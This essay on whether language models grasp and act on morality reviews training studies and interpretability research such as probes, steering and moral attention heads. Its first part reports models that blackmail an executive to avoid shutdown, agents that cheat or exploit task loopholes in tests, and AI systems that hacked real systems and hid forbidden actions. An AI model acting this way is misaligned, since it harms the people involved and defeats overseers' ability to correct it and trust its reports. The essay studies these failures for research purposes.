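These scores record whether agents cheated, but not what the models say about cheating. Gemini 3.8 Flash can probably explain why it is wrong to delete a colleague's file, and if so, its moral talk is a very poor guide to its behaviour. But to measure how far its words and actions diverge, someone would have to ask it about the same scenarios in a separate conversation.

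A low rate also has more than one possible explanation. GPT-6.2 Astra may avoid shortcuts because they would harm other people or mislead the user, or its developers may have penalised them in training until they became rare. To separate these explanations, researchers could tell an agent that the other team no longer needs the file. An agent that was protecting the team's work should now delete the file, while one that had only learned to avoid deleting other people's files might leave it alone.

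### Training a model on ethical reasons

In Anthropic's experiments on older Claude models, published in May 2026 by Jonathan Kutasov and colleagues, training on examples of resisting temptation worked much better once the examples included deliberation about ethics. This suggests that it matters a great deal whether developers train models on good reasoning or just on good behaviour. That choice shouldn't make much difference if models' reasons have no influence on their actions.

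In one test scenario, a model that handles a company's email discovers that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models that went on to blackmail Kyle often identified the moral problem. In a typical case, the model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead on the grounds that its main directive was to serve American interests, which it couldn't do after a shutdown.

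A model trained on conversations advising users about ethical dilemmas reasoned differently in the same scenario. It called the threat manipulative, considered several other ways to respond, and decided to comply with the shutdown because the company's leaders had approved it. The conversations included no such situation, yet about 3 million tokens of them worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

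The quality of the reasons seems to have mattered. To produce the advice, the researchers had a Claude model write an answer and then rewrite it to fit Anthropic's published principles as closely as possible. When they skipped the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19% instead of about 1%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about the principles and on stories about admirable AI characters, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

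This is the best evidence so far that teaching a model why something is wrong can change what it does. But it only concerns the effect of reasons during training. A model could learn better habits from reading good reasons and then act from habit, without its stated reasons affecting the decision. Many people became honest this way, through parents who explained why lying is wrong, and we don't usually say they are honest for the wrong reason.

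In the same research, however, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude. The reasons against blackmail don't depend on the blackmailer's name, so the model's good behaviour must have depended partly on something irrelevant. Anthropic suggests that with another name the model relied less on the character it had learned in safety training and more on what it had learned earlier about how AI systems behave in stories.

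The researchers also found that models trained on the principles gave different answers when asked "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The gap remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. It resembles Hare's distinction between sincere and inverted-commas moral judgements, because a model could accurately report what Claude is supposed to value as a fact about a character. Small changes in a question can affect a model's answer for many reasons, so the gap doesn't prove that this is happening, but a model that had fully adopted the values should give the same answer to both questions.

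Training on cases much like the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of blackmail close to zero, but in very different situations the model still misbehaved far more often than later models trained with the newer methods. The researchers therefore prefer training that looks unlike the test, and caution that even a perfect score shows only how a model behaves in the situations they thought to try.

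Anthropic's assessment was more cautious by December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also wrote that Claude and other AI systems had directed hacking attacks at real people's systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. This is compatible with the May experiments, which showed that reasons can transfer further than examples of good behaviour. Lindsey's statement implies that they often still do not transfer far enough.

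Poor generalisation counts against motivation even in the thin sense, which requires a stable disposition, but the model may still have some moral motivation. People who would never keep a customer's 45 sometimes pad their expenses, and we say that their honesty has limits. The name effect is harder to see as a limit of this kind, because it is hard to think of an honest person who becomes more willing to blackmail someone when addressed by a different name.

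### Knowing what people value without caring about it

People worried about the dangers of AI were arguing about the gap between knowledge and motivation before language models could say anything sensible about morality. Many of their critics thought an AI system clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what its makers meant. In his 2013 essay *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*, Rob Bensinger agreed that such a system could understand human values perfectly well, but denied that this would make it act on them.

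Bensinger argues that programmers have to give an AI system its goals early on, before it is clever enough to understand what they mean. If they make a mistake, the system may later realise what they wanted, but by then it is pursuing the goals they gave it and has no reason to replace them. The programmers could try to avoid this by telling the early system to adopt human values as soon as it understands them, but they would have to express that instruction correctly too, in a form that the early system follows. If they failed, the finished system would understand morality extremely well without being motivated by it.

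In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make people more optimistic about one part of this problem, which is specifying what people value in a form that a machine could use. Bensinger and his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had emphasised how hard this would be. Barnett argued that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people in ordinary cases, and that anyone could check its judgements by asking it. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes, or that it had solved the whole problem.

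Yudkowsky and Bensinger answered that they had always expected advanced systems to be able to predict what people value. They thought the difficulty was getting a system to prefer those values, and that its ability to describe them is no evidence that it has them. Barnett replied that he was instead talking about a usable standard for judging outcomes, which developers could then train a system to meet. One objection is that a standard may work in ordinary cases but fail when a powerful system searches for whatever scores highest, much as a pupil may learn to write bad essays that impress the examiner.

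Language models have weakened one part of Bensinger's argument, because developers no longer have to write goals for a system that understands nothing. A model first learns from its training text what people mean by words such as "honest", and its developers shape its behaviour afterwards. When Anthropic trains a model on documents about its principles, the model can already understand them, and the large fall in blackmail suggests that this helps. Barnett was right that a model's knowledge of human values would be useful to the people training it.

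But Bensinger's distinction between knowing and caring has held up well. The model that blackmailed Kyle had recognised that its plan might be blackmail, and some agents in AISI's tests considered whether an action was cheating before they took it. Knowing what people value was evidently not enough to stop them. Cheating rates also support the distinction, since they range from under 1% to over 60% among agents that very probably all know cheating is wrong. How agents act on that knowledge depends on how their developers trained them.

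This behaviour doesn't settle the larger dispute for either side, because that dispute is about systems much more capable than people. A model that behaves well when developers can correct it might not do so if it had the power to ignore them. The failures also have more than one possible explanation. A model that cheats may have a goal that conflicts with honesty, as Bensinger feared, or it may have no stable goals and follow whatever cues the situation provides.

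When Bensinger wrote that the genie doesn't care, he meant what steers its actions, not what it feels. In that sense, a model at the till would care about the customer if her mistake reliably determined how much change it gave her, regardless of what anyone called the model or what the manager hoped for. The models that Anthropic and AISI tested aren't yet that reliable, though some come much closer than others.

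## What researchers find inside language models when they judge moral cases

A model that tells the shop assistant to return the 45 may have based its answer on what the customer agreed to, or it may have reproduced a familiar passage. The answer could look the same either way, but the activity that produced it would differ. Researchers can study that activity in more detail than anyone can study a brain, because they can record every number in a neural network, rerun the same prompt, and change one number to see what happens. Working out what the numbers mean is harder.

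### Probes, autoencoders and patching

As a model processes a prompt, it keeps a long list of numbers called the hidden state for each token. Each layer updates these numbers, and their final values determine the model's next word. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens.

A linear probe tests whether the hidden state contains a particular piece of information, such as whether a customer in a story is mistaken. Researchers collect stories with and without a mistaken customer and record the hidden state for each. They then look for a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state that is positive when the customer is mistaken and negative when she isn't. If the sum also sorts new stories correctly, the hidden state contains the information. The weights define a direction in the space of possible hidden states, so researchers often talk about a model's "direction"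 for a concept.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the information researchers are looking for. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out that a probe meant to detect politicians may detect anything political unless researchers choose the contrasting examples carefully.

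Researchers use a probe to look for a concept they have already chosen, but a sparse autoencoder can also help them find concepts they didn't think to look for. Models seem to store more concepts than they have numbers available, so each number helps represent many concepts. The autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild the hidden state from a very large set of building blocks, called features, using only a few at a time. People then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and decide what it represents. They can misinterpret a feature, and the autoencoder can miss concepts.

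One feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. To check that the feature affected the model's answers, researchers raised its activity to ten times its normal maximum. When they then asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Changing a model's activity like this is called steering.

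Patching is another way to test whether part of a model affects its answer. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail. They then run one of the prompts again, but replace the output of a single component with its output from the other prompt. If the answer moves towards the other prompt's answer, the component contributes to the difference between the two answers, though patching doesn't show what the component computes.

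### Comforting and mocking a crying child

Several studies have called components of a model "moral" because those components respond differently to moral and neutral prompts. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) point out in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* that such a component could be responding to moral content, to conduct being judged by any kind of norm, or just to the word "morally" in the prompt.

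Researchers tested 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 227 pairs of short phrases, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". They added "is morally" or just "is" to each phrase and had the model predict the next word. The score is the total probability the model gives to 14 words such as "good" and "right", minus the total for 14 words such as "bad" and "wrong".

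Suppose a model scores 0.6 for comforting the child and −0.4 for mocking it. The researchers run the mocking prompt again with one attention head's output copied from the comforting prompt, and the score rises to −0.3, so that head has an effect of 0.1. They repeat this for every head. If the sizes of all the effects add up to 2, this head has a 5% share.

The researchers had used an earlier set of moral pairs to pick out the ten heads in each model that looked most specifically moral. Some of the new pairs also differ morally, but others differ by another standard, such as etiquette (greeting or avoiding your host) or prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip). Heads that responded to moral content should have had a larger share on the moral pairs than on the others.

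Averaged across the models, the ten heads' share was no larger on moral pairs than on other normative pairs. The ratio was 1.00 when the prompt ended in "morally" and 0.90 without that word. Even without it, the heads had four to five times the share of ten heads chosen at random, so they weren't just reacting to the word.

The models depended on these heads. Removing the ten heads' contribution reduced a model's preference for the better version of a pair by roughly a fifth to a quarter. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics benchmark, it reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads.

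So these models seem to use much the same components to judge mocking a child as to judge avoiding a host. The heads may do something broader than judge conduct, perhaps registering what is good or bad for a person. When the prompt didn't contain "morally", they had the same share on pairs such as winning and losing a raffle, where nobody has done anything right or wrong.

The controls are as important as the result. In Llama-3.2-1B, a simpler comparison of moral pairs with pairs about things such as the weather made 442 of the 512 heads look moral, because nearly every head had a larger effect on the moral prompts. That general difference almost disappeared when the researchers compared moral pairs with other normative pairs in the same wording. Five people who didn't know the researchers' labels rated how moral the difference within each pair was, from 0 to 3. The moral pairs averaged 2.8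 and the other normative pairs 0.2.

The autoencoder features that seemed to represent morality mostly responded to the word "morally". Phrases with no moral content, such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", activated them at 70 to 99% of the level that moral phrases containing the word did. Moral phrases without the word activated them at only 1 to 33% of that level. A researcher who had tested only prompts ending in "morally" could easily have mistaken these for features that represent morality. The autoencoders also captured little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so they may have missed a real moral feature.

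The models could still identify which of five standards was at stake. After five examples, they completed "is a matter of" with the right one 81 to 92% of the time. In seven of the eight smaller models, removing the direction for moral words weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11% and affected other pairs less. Recognising that a matter is moral seems to make a small difference to the verdict.

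The lack of separate machinery for morality doesn't show that these models can't understand it. Some psychologists think that people also judge morals and manners with one general capacity. A more serious limitation is that "mocking" is an unpleasant word in almost any sentence, so a head could carry the difference between the two phrases without representing anything about the child. The story of the 50 note would make a harder pair, because the customer says "keep the change" in both versions but knows what she has handed over in only one.

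The results also concern verdicts more than decisions. The researchers labelled the two versions A and B and had the models choose one. In this test, only six or seven of the 14 models were affected more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets. C's grasp of morality shows in what C decides to do, but the heads that lead a model to call an act good may not be the ones that lead it to choose that act.

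### How different moral concerns fit together

Moral foundations theory in psychology holds that people's moral judgements draw on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of the six and compared the resulting directions in models from the OLMo family.

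The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarities would be close to 1 if the model represented only whether a sentence was about morality, and close to 0 if it represented the six concerns as having nothing in common. The average was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six probes for non-moral properties such as tense and number. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model distinguishes the concerns but also represents something they share, and considers this a precondition for moral reasoning.

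What they share may not be specifically moral. Sentences about cruelty and betrayal are also more emotional than the neutral sentences in the study, and Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges not testing whether this explains the result. Liga's finding that models use the same heads for many kinds of evaluation makes that explanation a real possibility. The probes were also at least 94% accurate after the smallest model's first layer, before the model has done much to combine the words, so vocabulary alone may be enough to tell a sentence about loyalty from a neutral one.

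The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty will form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The models showed no sign of this grouping and most often paired care with sanctity. But there are only ten ways to divide six things into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten. The test therefore could not have confirmed the prediction at the usual significance threshold of one in twenty.

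Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The overlap between a dilemma's direction and the directions of the two concerns in conflict averaged about 12% at its highest, against 4% for unrelated concerns. Reblitz-Richardson takes the remaining 88% as evidence that the model represents the moral tension itself. But the dilemmas were short stories and the other sentences were plain statements, and the paper's own analysis found that differences in style account for part of the separation.

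In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) went beyond probes by changing the models' activity. They studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of which had been trained to act as assistants. They derived directions for five of the concerns from short scenarios and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled. The directions picked out the right posts even in models without assistant training, though only slightly better than chance in the weakest cases.

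Next the researchers added each direction to a model's hidden state while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, the answers shifted steadily as they increased the direction's strength. Adding the loyalty direction made a model rate loyalty as more important. Autoencoder features had similar effects, and some were quite specific. One Llama model had separate care features for physical suffering and emotional distress.

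Yu and colleagues conclude that models do more than mimic moral language. Their experiments show that steering a model along these directions can change what it writes. However, a system that only predicted how people fill in questionnaires would also need to represent loyalty, and changing that representation would change its predictions. The experiments are therefore better evidence against crude word-matching than against the possibility that models grasp morality only from the outside, as a pattern in what people say.

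### Representations of emotion

Feelings seem to help people notice what matters morally. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for something that might play a similar role in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then got a direction for each emotion by averaging the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories.

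The directions responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller for back pain, activity along the directions varied with the dose, even though only that number in the prompt changed.

The researchers then had Claude choose between pairs of activities and ranked the activities with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. Steering with the "blissful" direction while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points. On the usual Elo scale, this would raise its chance of being chosen over an equally popular activity from 50% to about 77%. Steering with the "hostile" direction lowered scores by an average of 303 points, which would reduce the chance to about 15%. Emotion representations also influenced how often Claude flattered users, exploited loopholes in tasks or used blackmail.

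Sofroniew and colleagues call these "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply the model feels anything. They also found no lasting activity that amounted to Claude's own mood. The directions respond to whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, so the one for guilt becomes active when a user has forgotten their mother's birthday. If it became active while a model was short-changing a customer, we could not infer that the model felt guilty, because the model might be representing how an assistant in a story would feel.

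*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares these findings with what emotions do in animals and people, and finds a partial match. Fear reorganises a person's attention and changes how fast they decide and what they are motivated to do. Claude's representations changed its output without this wider reorganisation.

Such a representation would matter for moral understanding if it led a model to detect things it would otherwise miss. To test this, researchers could suppress the directions for guilt and compassion, give the model a story in which the customer's poor sight is one detail among many, and check how often the model still mentions it. If it did so less often, that would suggest that the representations do some of what feeling does for people.

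### What a moral version of each tier would need

Beckmann and Queloz think of understanding as seeing connections, and distinguish three tiers. Conceptual understanding connects the different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and tracks how those facts change. Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that explains them.

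Their main example of keeping track of facts is the model that learned Othello from lists of moves. The first researchers to study it needed a complicated probe to read the board from its activity. Others later found that simple linear probes worked if they labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". So a probe may fail only because researchers have described the concept differently from how the model represents it.

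The example of principled understanding is a small network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 55 + 71 = 13. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on others. Much later in training, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had begun to represent numbers as angles on a circle and add them by rotation, which gives the right remainder automatically. The training rewarded correct answers but penalised large weights, which pushed the network to replace what it had memorised with a simpler method that works for every sum.

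In the shop story, evidence for each tier might look like this:

| Tier | What researchers would need to find |
|---|---|
| Conceptual | A feature for cheating that responds to it in any wording, ignores things that are merely unpleasant, and affects verdicts |
| State-of-the-world | A record of what the customer believes and has agreed to, which changes when she learns that the note is a 50 |
| Principled | A mechanism that gets from what people have agreed to what others may keep, and works in stories unlike any in the training text |

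The moral studies come closest to demonstrating the conceptual tier, but Liga's results show how easily a feature for a word can be mistaken for a feature for a concept. None of the studies demonstrates the other two tiers. To test for the state-of-the-world tier, researchers could use the version in which the customer says "keep the change" but thinks the note is a 5. If they edited the model's record so that the customer knows it is a 50, the model's answer should change from returning 45 to keeping all 47.

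Finding such a mechanism would not guarantee that the model relies on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe models as a "motley mix" of good and bad methods working side by side. One Claude model adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the last digits. In logic puzzles, researchers have found a mechanism that follows the form of an argument correctly but is overridden by others that respond to how plausible the statements sound. A model might similarly track what the customer agreed to, yet the phrase "keep the change" might still affect its judgment. This could also explain why rewording a scenario sometimes reverses a model's choice.

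All three tiers are compatible with an external grasp, since they would improve A's predictions too. To find evidence of an internal grasp, researchers would have to study the model's mechanism while it runs the till. If editing the record of the customer's beliefs changed how much money the model handed back, the model would be using those beliefs to decide. If the edit changed only its forecasts of what people would condemn, the model would be more like Hart's observer.

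### Structure that comes from text

Reblitz-Richardson attributes the arrangement of moral concerns in the OLMo models to the statistics of their training text. Yu and colleagues also think moral structure can emerge from the statistics of language, but they treat this as an interesting fact about morality. A sceptic would say that the researchers have only found patterns in how people write.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model may learn how emotions relate to each other without having any, because it compresses human writing that already relates fear to anger and shame in complex ways. Steering doesn't refute this, since changing any representation that helps to predict text will affect the text. Evidence that a model has emotions of its own would have to involve something that tracks the model's own history and circumstances.

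This seems right about emotions, and it applies equally to values. Finding a direction for loyalty in a model doesn't show that the model is loyal. The argument is weaker against the claim that a model tracks moral reasons. The small network also learned addition from patterns in its training data, and the method it learned was correct. If a model used the customer's mistaken belief to reach the right answer in stories unlike anything in print, it would be following the reason, even though it had learned to do so from text.

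Nobody is close to fully explaining how a large model reaches a moral verdict. Liga and colleagues can't say exactly what the ten heads in their study compute, and removing those heads leaves most of a model's preference in place. So for now, failing to find a mechanism is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

Some disagreements would remain even if researchers had a complete account of how a model works. Suppose they could follow every step by which a model explains why keeping the 45 is wrong, and found that none of those steps affects what the model does at the till. Dishaw would say that the model fails to grasp how the wrongness bears on what to do. Someone who thinks understanding also requires motivation would say that even a model that concluded it should return the money would fall short if it had no inclination to do so. They could agree about what every component does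 and still disagree about what counts as understanding. Véliz and Simonelli also could not use a probe, even one that detects the concept of pain with perfect accuracy, to determine whether a system needs to have felt pain in order to have that concept.
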